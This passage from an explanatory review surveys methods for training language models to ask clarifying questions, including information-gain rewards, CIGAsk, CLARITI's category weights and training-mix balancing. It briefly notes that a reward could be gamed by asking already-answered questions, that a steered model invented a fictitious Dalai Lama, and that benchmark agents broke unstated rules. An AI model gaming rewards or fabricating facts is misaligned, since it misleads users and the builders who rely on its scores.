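Here *h* gives the activations at a particular layer, *a*ᵢ is an ambiguous sentence, *b*ᵢ is its clear rewrite, and *N* is the number of training pairs. Adding the direction to the activations made models more likely to label a sentence ambiguous, and subtracting it made them less likely to do so. The effect was weak, but stronger on ambiguous sentences than on clear ones.

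Four directions don't imply four separate representations, because the method produces a direction for any set of pairs. If the researchers had split the lexical examples in half at random, they would have got two lexical directions. What matters is how similar the directions are, which researchers usually measure with the cosine:

$$\cos(v_1, v_2) = \frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{\lVert v_1 \rVert \, \lVert v_2 \rVert}$$

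A value near 1 would suggest one shared representation of ambiguity, and a value near 0 would suggest separate ones. Neither the paper nor its appendices report this figure for the four directions. Even a high value would be hard to interpret, because the researchers used the same prompt to ask whether each sentence was ambiguous. All four directions could partly represent a tendency to answer "yes".

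A few details suggest that the directions may not be specific to their categories. In one example, the researchers added the syntactic direction while a model answered a question about when the current Dalai Lama was born. The model then said that "current Dalai Lama" could refer to different people, which isn't a syntactic ambiguity. It also invented a fifteenth Dalai Lama, born in 1965, as the second reading. So the direction can make a model claim that an input is ambiguous when it isn't.

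Similarly, the direction that most improved Llama-3.3-70B's confidence estimates was scope on one set of questions, lexical on another and syntactic on a third. There is no obvious reason why each category worked best on that particular set. This pattern would make sense if the directions were largely interchangeable, but it could also be noise, since they didn't consistently beat random directions.

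Nikas and colleagues then used the four directions in a training method called DART, which aims to make a model's confidence match its accuracy. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert (I-P)(h-h_0)\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong answers. In the second, *h* − *h*₀ is the change in the activations since training began, and *P* keeps only the part of that change along the four directions. The second term therefore penalises the rest of the change. The weight λ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, so the restriction is strongest on questions the model already gets right.

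On a set of ambiguous questions, Llama-3.3-70B's calibration error, roughly the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 0.543 before training. It fell to 0.127 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.136 with DART using random directions, and 0.090 with DART using the ambiguity directions. The ambiguity directions helped, but ordinary fine-tuning alone produced most of the improvement.

The experiment doesn't compare four directions with a single merged one, and it measures confidence rather than clarifying questions. Nikas and colleagues also caution that DART's success doesn't necessarily mean they have found representations of ambiguity itself. They didn't compare the directions with representations of general uncertainty or question difficulty.

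### Rewarding information instead of categories

If asking is one skill, a reward may not need categories at all. It could score a question by how much the answer is likely to reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, *G*. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for goals with probabilities *p*ᵢ is

$$H(G) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy after the answer:

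$$\text{IG} = H(G) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[H(G \mid \text{answer})\bigr]$$

The office request to send the report to "the team" has four possible goals, because there are two teams (sales and planning) and two channels (email and chat). If the four goals are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

| Question | Average entropy after the answer | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Which file format do you want? | 2 bits | 0 bits |
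| Should I email the sales team? | 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Which team? | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Email or chat? | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Which team, and by email or chat? | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The answer to the second question is "yes" a quarter of the time, which leaves no uncertainty. The rest of the time it is "no", which leaves three goals and an entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits.

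"The team" is an ambiguous phrase and the unstated channel is missing information, but asking about either yields 1 bit, so the builder doesn't have to categorize each gap. The gain also depends on what the assistant already expects. If nine out of ten reports go to the planning team, asking which team yields only 0.47 bits.

A real request has far too many possible goals to list. In training, however, the builder knows the correct one, *g*\*, and can check whether the user's reply made it more probable:

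$$r = \log P(g^* \mid x, q, a) - \log P(g^* \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the conversation so far, *q* is the question and *a* is the reply. In the office example, asking "Which team?" raises the probability of the correct goal from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of 1 bit. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the average of *r* over the possible goals and replies equals the expected information gain.

### A small model that asks on an agent's behalf

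Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used this reward to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model that works alongside a customer-service agent. After each tool call, the small model decides whether to ask the user a question. They trained it on retail tasks and tested it on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table shows the success rate of one agent, Qwen3-8B, with different versions of the small model.

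| Version | Retail | Airline | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge's rating of its questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

The improvement in success rate over having no small model comes from only about two retail tasks and one or two airline tasks. The result is more convincing across all five agents that Deng and colleagues tested, because success rose for every agent in both domains. On average it went from 23.6% to 27.3%, rising more on airline tasks (5.4 points) than on retail tasks (1.4 points). Airlines are again a new domain, and the paper doesn't report results by category, so we don't know whether the airline tasks had kinds of gaps that were absent from the retail ones.

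The model also learned from the reward when not to ask. If it asks nothing, *r* is 0, while an irrelevant question can lower the probability of the correct goal and make *r* negative. The model learned to ask less than a third as often as before, without labels showing which requests were ambiguous.

### CIGAsk and the decision to ask

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* uses a similar reward in a method called CIGAsk. CIGAsk measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct final answer and adds this to the bonus based on the dataset's ambiguity labels. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text, and removed each part of the reward in turn.

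| Reward | Answer score (F1) | Asked on ambiguous questions | Asked on clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| No information gain | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| No ambiguity bonus | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bonus has by far the larger effect on how often the model asks, while information gain mostly makes the questions more useful. CIGAsk therefore does not need categories, but it still needs each request to be labeled as ambiguous or not.

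The way CIGAsk processes the reward may explain why it needs the label and Deng and colleagues' method doesn't. CIGAsk compares each question's information gain only with that of other questions in the same group of attempts, so an average question earns nothing from this part of the reward, even if it was much better than not asking. Deng and colleagues include attempts with no question in the comparison, at a reward of 0, so a useful question gains an advantage over not asking.

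The two papers also differ on which model should calculate the probabilities. Deng and colleagues use the model they are training, and its reward rose steadily. The CIGAsk researchers use a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. When they used the model being trained instead, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607, and the model asked for clarification on only 23.3% of ambiguous questions. The score also fell, to 0.677, when a 3-billion-parameter model played the simulated user. In a check of eight replies, only one matched what the user was supposed to want.

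CIGAsk also scored well on two other datasets, but the researchers retrained the model on each, so these results show that the method works on other data but don't show that the skill carries over. The PACIFIC model provides a better test because it was also given two sets of trivia and search questions that it hadn't trained on. It asked a clarifying question on 5.6% of one set and 9.4% of the other. The test didn't label which questions were ambiguous, so these rates don't show whether the model asked at the right times.

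The wording of the model's questions is more informative. On PACIFIC, where questions often omit the year, it asks things like "Which period are you asking about?" On the new questions, it asked "Which year are you asking about?" about an Oscar winner and "Which episode are you asking about?" about a television series. The model seems to have learned a fixed form of question but can fill it with a detail that financial tables never involve. This is only a hint, since few examples are published, but it doesn't fully fit either hypothesis.

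### When information isn't worth a question

Information gain treats all uncertainty alike, even when some of it hardly matters. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, argue that an assistant should ask only if the answer is likely to improve its action by more than the question costs. In its simplest form, the rule is to ask if

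$$\mathbb{E}_a\Bigl[\max_d \mathbb{E}[U(d,G) \mid a]\Bigr] - c > \max_d \mathbb{E}[U(d,G)]$$

*U*(*d*, *G*) is the value of taking action *d* when the user's goal is *G*, and *c* is the penalty for asking. The left side is the value of acting after the answer *a*, minus *c*, and the right side is the value of acting now.

In the office example, suppose that a model loses 10 points for sending the report to the wrong team, 1 for using the wrong channel, and 2 for asking a question. A guess about the team is wrong half the time, so guessing loses 5 points on average, 3 more than asking. Guessing the channel loses 0.5 points on average, 1.5 fewer than asking. Both questions still have an information gain of 1 bit.

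Nguyen-Hien and colleagues applied the full version of this rule to household tasks in which the user has unstated preferences. Without any training, their assistant satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, versus 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. In another test, the user could correct the assistant after it acted, and the assistant often determined that asking first would have no benefit over a later correction.

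To apply the rule, a builder has to estimate how serious each possible mistake would be. The builder can do this separately for every request or use the category as a shortcut, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues did for bug reports.

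## Does balanced coverage change what a model learns?

Builders must decide how many training tasks each category gets. They can match how often each kind of gap occurs in real requests (natural frequency), give every category the same share (balanced coverage), or favour the categories where a gap does the most harm (impact weighting). No published study appears to have compared these mixes on clarification tasks with the amount of training data held constant. The closest evidence comes from a model that asks about bug reports and from a shopping game with tasks balanced by difficulty.

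### Three ways to divide the tasks

The table divides 1,000 removed details among the six categories that Vijayvargiya and colleagues found in bug reports. The first column scales the paper's figures for how often each category is missing, and the last column uses the category weights from the paper's reward.

| Missing information | Natural frequency | Equal shares | Impact weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
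| Error information | 394 | 167 | 340 |
| Implementation details | 224 | 167 | 184 |
| Expected behaviour | 200 | 167 | 105 |
| External references | 91 | 167 | 65 |
| Reproduction steps | 73 | 167 | 143 |
| Version or environment | 18 | 167 | 163 |

If gaps appear in training at their natural frequency, the model practises most on the ones it will meet most often. It also learns how common each gap is, which helps it decide when to ask. Suppose a hint is four times as likely to appear in a report that lacks the software version as in one that includes it. If 3% of reports lack the version, the hint raises the probability that it is missing from 3% to 11%. If one in six training reports lacks it, the same hint raises the probability from about 17% to 44%. A model trained on the second set would probably ask about versions too often.

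The case for equal shares is that 18 examples may be too few to learn from. Without training, models may also overlook a rare gap, and a natural mix would give them little chance to learn to notice it.

Impact weighting makes sense when some mistakes do much more harm than others, as when agents in AM-Bench broke rules omitted from the request. But the builder needs a reliable estimate of that harm.

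All three mixes concern what a model should ask about. Builders can separately set how many training requests are complete, which also affects when the model asks. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, for example, prepared two training sets for the fine-tuned model in their comparison, with 3.8 and 1.7 examples of asking for each example of acting. The sets also differed in size (2,669 and 1,547 examples), and their design did not use the categories.

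### How much could the mix matter?

Suppose that a model trained on *n* tasks in a category fails on a fraction 10/*n* of new cases, so doubling the tasks halves the failures. Suppose also that training in one category doesn't help with another, and that in use the model is given 1,600 cases with missing file names and 100 with unclear pronouns. The table shows how it would do after 1,000 training tasks.

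| Mix | File-name tasks | Pronoun tasks | Failures | Harm if a pronoun failure counts 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural frequency | 941 | 59 | 17 + 17 = 34 | 17 + 272 = 289 |
| Equal shares | 500 | 500 | 32 + 2 = 34 | 32 + 32 = 64 |
| In between | 800 | 200 | 20 + 5 = 25 | 20 + 80 = 100 |

Natural frequency and equal shares lead to the same number of failures, and a mix between them does better. Under these assumptions, the best number of tasks for category *k* is

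$$n_k \propto \sqrt{p_k h_k}$$

where *p* is how often the gap occurs and *h* is the harm of each failure. A gap that is 16 times as common should get only four times as many tasks. But if the rarer failure is also 16 times as harmful, perhaps because the agent sends a private message to the wrong person, equal shares are best.

The result depends on both assumptions. If asking for clarification is largely a single skill, training on tasks in one category will also reduce failures in the others, and the mix of categories will matter less.

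Builders can apply impact weights by making more tasks in the important categories or by changing the reward, but the two have different effects. Giving nine times the reward on 18 version tasks still leaves the model with only 18 examples. It would also have almost no effect in GRPO, because multiplying every score on a task by nine also multiplies the standard deviation by nine, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Weights work better when they distinguish between attempts at the same task, as they do in Vijayvargiya and colleagues' model, CLARITI.

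### Where CLARITI's weights come from

CLARITI is an 8-billion-parameter model that asks questions about an incomplete bug report before a separate agent attempts the repair. To estimate how much each category of information matters, Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 write three incomplete versions of each of 500 reports. They sampled 700 of the 1,500 versions, each with one to three categories hidden, and had an agent attempt the repairs without asking questions. It fixed 23.7% of the bugs, compared with 43.8% when it had the full reports.

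The researchers divided the credit for success using Shapley values, a method from game theory. A category's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the categories could become available. With only two categories, error information (*e*) and version (*v*), the value of the first would be

$$\phi_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(e) - f(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(e,v) - f(v)\bigr]$$

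where *f* is the success rate with the information in brackets. Suppose an agent fixes 20% of bugs with neither, 40% with the error alone, 24% with the version alone, and 50% with both. The error's value is half of 20 + 26, or 23 points, and the version's is half of 4 + 10, or 7 points. Together they account for the full gain of 30 points.

The researchers trained three statistical models to predict success from the available information, divided into six categories, and averaged the resulting absolute values. Error information had the highest average at 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098. External references had the lowest at 0.036. The weights in the paper's main table match these averages divided by their total.

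The ranking is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers describe the order as an indicative trend. They report that the statistical models were more than 80% accurate, compared with 52% for always predicting the more common outcome. But the agent failed on 76.3% of the incomplete reports, so always predicting failure should be about 76% accurate on them.

The averages also depend on how often a category was available. In the simplest of the three models, a logistic regression, a category with coefficient β that is available in a fraction *p* of cases has an average absolute value of

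$$2\,|\beta|\,p\,(1-p)$$

If two categories matter equally, one hidden in half the cases gets a weight of 0.5β and one hidden in a tenth gets 0.18β. The weights therefore depend on frequency as well as impact, although impact weighting is supposed to separate the two.

The argument for correcting the natural mix also depends on which gap is most common, which is error information in the paper's table but expected behaviour in its text. If the text is correct, a model that asked about gaps in proportion to their frequency would average a weight of 0.170 per question, close to the 0.167 for an even spread. If the table is correct, the average would be 0.215, because the most common gap would also have the highest weight. Of the five annotated reports in the paper's appendix, four lack expected behaviour and three lack error information. This fits the text slightly better, but five reports are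 too few to settle the question.

### What the reward encourages

CLARITI's reward is the average of four scores for the set of questions it asks about a report:

- **Non-redundancy** is the share of questions that the incomplete report doesn't already answer.
- **Diversity** is the share that don't closely resemble other questions about the same report or recent questions about other reports.
- **Answerability** is the share that the full report answers.
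- **Relevance** is the average weight of the questions' categories.

The scores apply in this order, and a set of questions that fails one stage earns nothing for the later ones. For example, if more than half the questions in a set are redundant, the set earns nothing for answerability. Without this rule, a model could earn points by asking for details already in the report, since the full report would answer those questions too.

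The choice of category would have little effect on the reward under the weights in the paper's main table. Suppose CLARITI asks three distinct, answerable questions about the error, the reproduction steps and the version. The relevance score is (0.340 + 0.143 + 0.163)/3 = 0.215, and the reward is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.215)/4 = 0.804. Replacing the version question with a second distinct question about the error raises the reward by only 0.015. If the version question were unanswerable, the reward would fall by 0.083.

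The actual influence may have been larger. An appendix lists a second set of weights, from 1.0 for error information to 0.23 for external references, and on that scale the same replacement adds 0.034. Expected behaviour ranks above reproduction steps in the appendix but below them in the main table. The paper's relevance scores, 0.580 for GPT-5 and 0.622 for CLARITI, roughly match the appendix weights and can't be compared with averages based on the main table.

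Averaging the weights can also lower the relevance score when a question is added, even if the agent needs both answers. A single question about the error has a relevance of 0.340, but adding a question about reproduction steps lowers it to 0.242. CLARITI asked more questions with the relevance score than without it, although one would expect the averaging to discourage extra questions.

### Did the category weights help?

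Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested CLARITI on 250 incomplete reports. GPT-5 played the user and took its answers from the full reports.

| Questions from | Bugs fixed | Questions per report | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| CLARITI after imitation training only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38.2% |
| CLARITI without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34.1% |
| CLARITI without the relevance score | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39.0% |
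| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |

CLARITI and GPT-5 did about equally well, differing by three bugs (92 against 89). More importantly, CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions.

CLARITI also asked about different things. The average weight per question is

$$\bar{w} = \sum_k q_k w_k$$

where *q* is the share of questions about category *k* and *w* is its weight. Using the main table's weights, this gives 0.164 for GPT-5 and 0.188 for CLARITI, compared with 0.167 for an even spread. CLARITI's listed shares add up to only 96.6%. If the remaining questions were irrelevant and earned nothing, 0.188 is correct, and if the table simply omits some relevant questions, the figure is probably a little higher. Either way, training moved CLARITI's questions only modestly towards the categories with high weights.

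For a report about unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI first asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, which count as error information. GPT-5 first asked about software versions and configuration. In another case, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, and CLARITI asked nothing.

Removing the relevance score lowered the number of bugs fixed from 92 to 80. This is the best available evidence for impact weighting in clarification training, but it is weak. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about −3.5 to 13 percentage points for the difference in fix rate, which includes zero. Both versions attempted the same reports, so a paired analysis might give a narrower interval. The version without the score also asked fewer questions, so part of the difference may come from the agent receiving less information.

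Removing the relevance score removes both the preference for error information and the reward for asking about any of the six categories instead of something irrelevant. The comparison also lacks a version with equal weights for all six categories, which would separate these effects. Vijayvargiya and colleagues say that without the score, questions cluster around external references and expected behaviour, but they don't report each category's share of those questions. Elsewhere they say that questions would follow natural frequency, but that doesn't explain a cluster around external references, which are missing from only 15% of reports.

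Answerability had a larger effect than the category weights. Without the answerability score, the agent fixed 61 bugs, hardly more than when it asked no questions, although the relevance score stayed high at 0.613. A user can share a stack trace but may not know the order in which the program's internal components run. Impact weighting therefore needs to account for what users know as well as what the agent needs.

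### Balancing tasks by the number of questions

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, report one of the few experiments with a balanced training set, although they balanced it by difficulty. They built a game from SIMMC 2.1, a collection of shopping dialogues. A customer refers to an item, such as "that jacket", and the model either names one of the listed candidates or asks about something like its brand, price or position. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question costs 0.1. If *a* is the model's accuracy and *q̄* the average number of questions, the average reward is

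$$\bar{r} = (2a - 1) - 0.1\,\bar{q}$$

The researchers calculated how many questions each task needs by having a program that knows the answer choose the question that best splits the remaining candidates. Of the 11,082 real training tasks, 7,405 need no question, 2,613 need one, 840 need two and 162 need three. Of the other 62, 15 need four or five questions and 47 can't be resolved. The researchers then added 18,600 tasks by changing the list of candidates and the intended item in real ambiguous requests, which brought the groups that need one, two and three questions up to 7,405 each.

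The table shows the results after imitation training, in which the model learned to copy the program's decisions. The last column covers a sample of 100 tasks that need at least two questions.

| Training tasks | Reward | Accuracy | Accuracy when two or more questions are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 real | 0.688 | 86.7% | 33% |
| 11,035 real | 0.908 | 97.4% | 71% |
| 11,035 real and 18,600 added | 0.938 | 99.0% | 88% |

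The harder tasks can account for the entire gain from the added data. They make up about 9.3% of the test, so a 17-point improvement on them raises overall accuracy by 1.6 points, which is the difference between the last two rows. On a test with equal numbers of tasks needing zero, one, two and three questions, the same improvement would raise overall accuracy by about 8.5 points. A test with a natural mix can therefore make a large improvement on rare tasks look small.

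The experiment can't show that balance caused the improvement, because the balanced set is also 2.7 times as large. Going from 150 to 11,035 real tasks raised accuracy on the harder tasks from 33% to 71% without any deliberate balancing, so more data clearly helps on its own. A fairer comparison would use two sets of 11,035 tasks, one of them with equal numbers from each group.

The added tasks made little difference to when the model started asking. After 150 examples, it already had an F1 score of 0.97 for asking about ambiguous requests and answering clear ones. Deciding whether to ask is easy in this game because a clear request comes with a single candidate. The model still had to learn which questions to ask and when to stop.

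Every ambiguous task in the game involves referential ambiguity, so the study balances difficulty within a single category and doesn't show whether a model needs equal practice with, say, unclear references and missing dates. It suggests that a training set balanced across categories could still give a model too little practice with tasks that need more than one question, if nearly all its tasks need only one.

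### The run that stopped asking second questions

After imitation training on the balanced set, Khebour and Krishnaswamy continued with reinforcement learning on the real tasks alone. This returned the model to a mix in which two-thirds of the tasks need no question and about 9% need more than one.

In one of five GRPO runs with different random seeds, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 tasks. By the end, it answered after one question in 84% of the tasks that needed two or more. The reward didn't favour this behaviour. With two candidates left, guessing earns 0 points on average, while asking a question that identifies the right one earns 0.9. The run still scored 0.881 overall because few tasks need a second question.

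The natural mix of tasks may have contributed, since few updates involved tasks that need a second question. A model trained on the real tasks with a second method, ArCHer, also got worse at stopping after the right number of questions. It did so in 64.7% of the tasks that needed two, down from 89.1% before reinforcement learning.

However, the mix can't be the whole explanation, because the other GRPO runs used the same tasks without a comparable collapse on the main test. The results on a smaller development set are harder to interpret, because they imply that one GRPO run asked no questions there, even though every run kept asking on the main test. Repeating the GRPO runs on a balanced set of the same size would test whether the mix matters.

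BACE, the researchers' own method, avoided the problem without further training of the question writer. At each turn, the model from imitation training writes both a question and an answer, and a separately trained component chooses which to use. This component tracks which candidates are still possible. In over 99% of its decisions, it followed the rule of asking while more than one remained. All five runs ended with a reward of about 0.940.

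BACE didn't need the added tasks. In a shorter experiment with three runs per version, it scored 0.945 when the question writer had learned from real tasks only and 0.935 when it had also learned from the added ones. The version trained only on real tasks more often asked too many questions, but its answers were more accurate. BACE does balance some of its training data, though. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers resampled the chooser's training examples so that half had more than one candidate left. This balanced the decision between asking and answering rather than the number of questions a task needs.

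### Do larger categories improve more?

A training set with uneven categories is indirect evidence of how often each kind of ambiguity occurs naturally. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) collects 173 ambiguous questions about company filings. One is about Meta's operating income, which could mean the figure for the whole company or for one of its segments. This kind of ambiguity accounts for 94 questions, and another 63 concern the definition of a financial measure. Only nine concern accounting policy, such as whether a company counts revenue all at once or over time, and seven concern the time period. The taxonomy also includes the version of the filing, but no question has this as its main category.

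Fine-tuning a small model with guidance about the categories raised the share of cases in which it asked about the right category from 25% to 69%. Most of the improvement was in categories with plenty of examples, and there was none in accounting policy. This is consistent with a model needing practice in each category, but the test had only 51 questions, of which perhaps three were about accounting policy. That category may also be harder, since none of the models tested without this training asked about it. The study doesn't include a balanced training set, which could help show whether the cause was too little practice or a harder category.

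More examples don't always bring a larger gain. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models to ask for clarification when a question about an image was ambiguous. Their training set, ClearVQA, has 7,305 examples of referential ambiguity and 5,236 of misspellings that could change a question's meaning. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose by 4.9 points on referential ambiguity and 8.4 on misspellings. The researchers suggest that misspellings are easier to clarify because the image often shows what the user meant. Giving each type the same number of examples would therefore not guarantee equal improvement, and it might be better to add tasks of the type where extra examples help most.

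### Comparisons with equal amounts of data

*UniToolCall* (2026), which studies how models learn to use tools, compared training sets of 979 examples each. Some sets contained only one kind of task, such as tasks that take several turns of conversation, and another mixed the kinds. Training on one kind mainly improved performance on that kind. The set with only multi-turn tasks led to the best multi-turn score, but the mixed set led to the best score on tasks that need a chain of tool calls. At least for tool use, the mix can therefore change what a model learns even when the amount of data stays the same.

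*AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), a closer parallel to balanced coverage, fine-tuned language models to classify texts about innovation. The researchers compared training sets with equal classes to sets with natural class proportions, at sizes from 100 examples upwards. With equal classes, performance improved more smoothly and peaked higher. In one of the two studies, two Mistral models trained on the natural proportions did worse than the same models without fine-tuning until they had 2,000 training examples.

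That comparison used the average F1 across classes, which counts a rare class as much as a common one and so tends to favour balanced training. The choice of measure could also decide a comparison of clarification mixes. Suppose one model handles 95% of missing file names and 40% of unclear pronouns, and another handles 90% and 70%. The second has the better average across categories, 80% against 67.5%. But if nine out of ten gaps are missing file names, the first handles 89.5% of all gaps and the second 88%.
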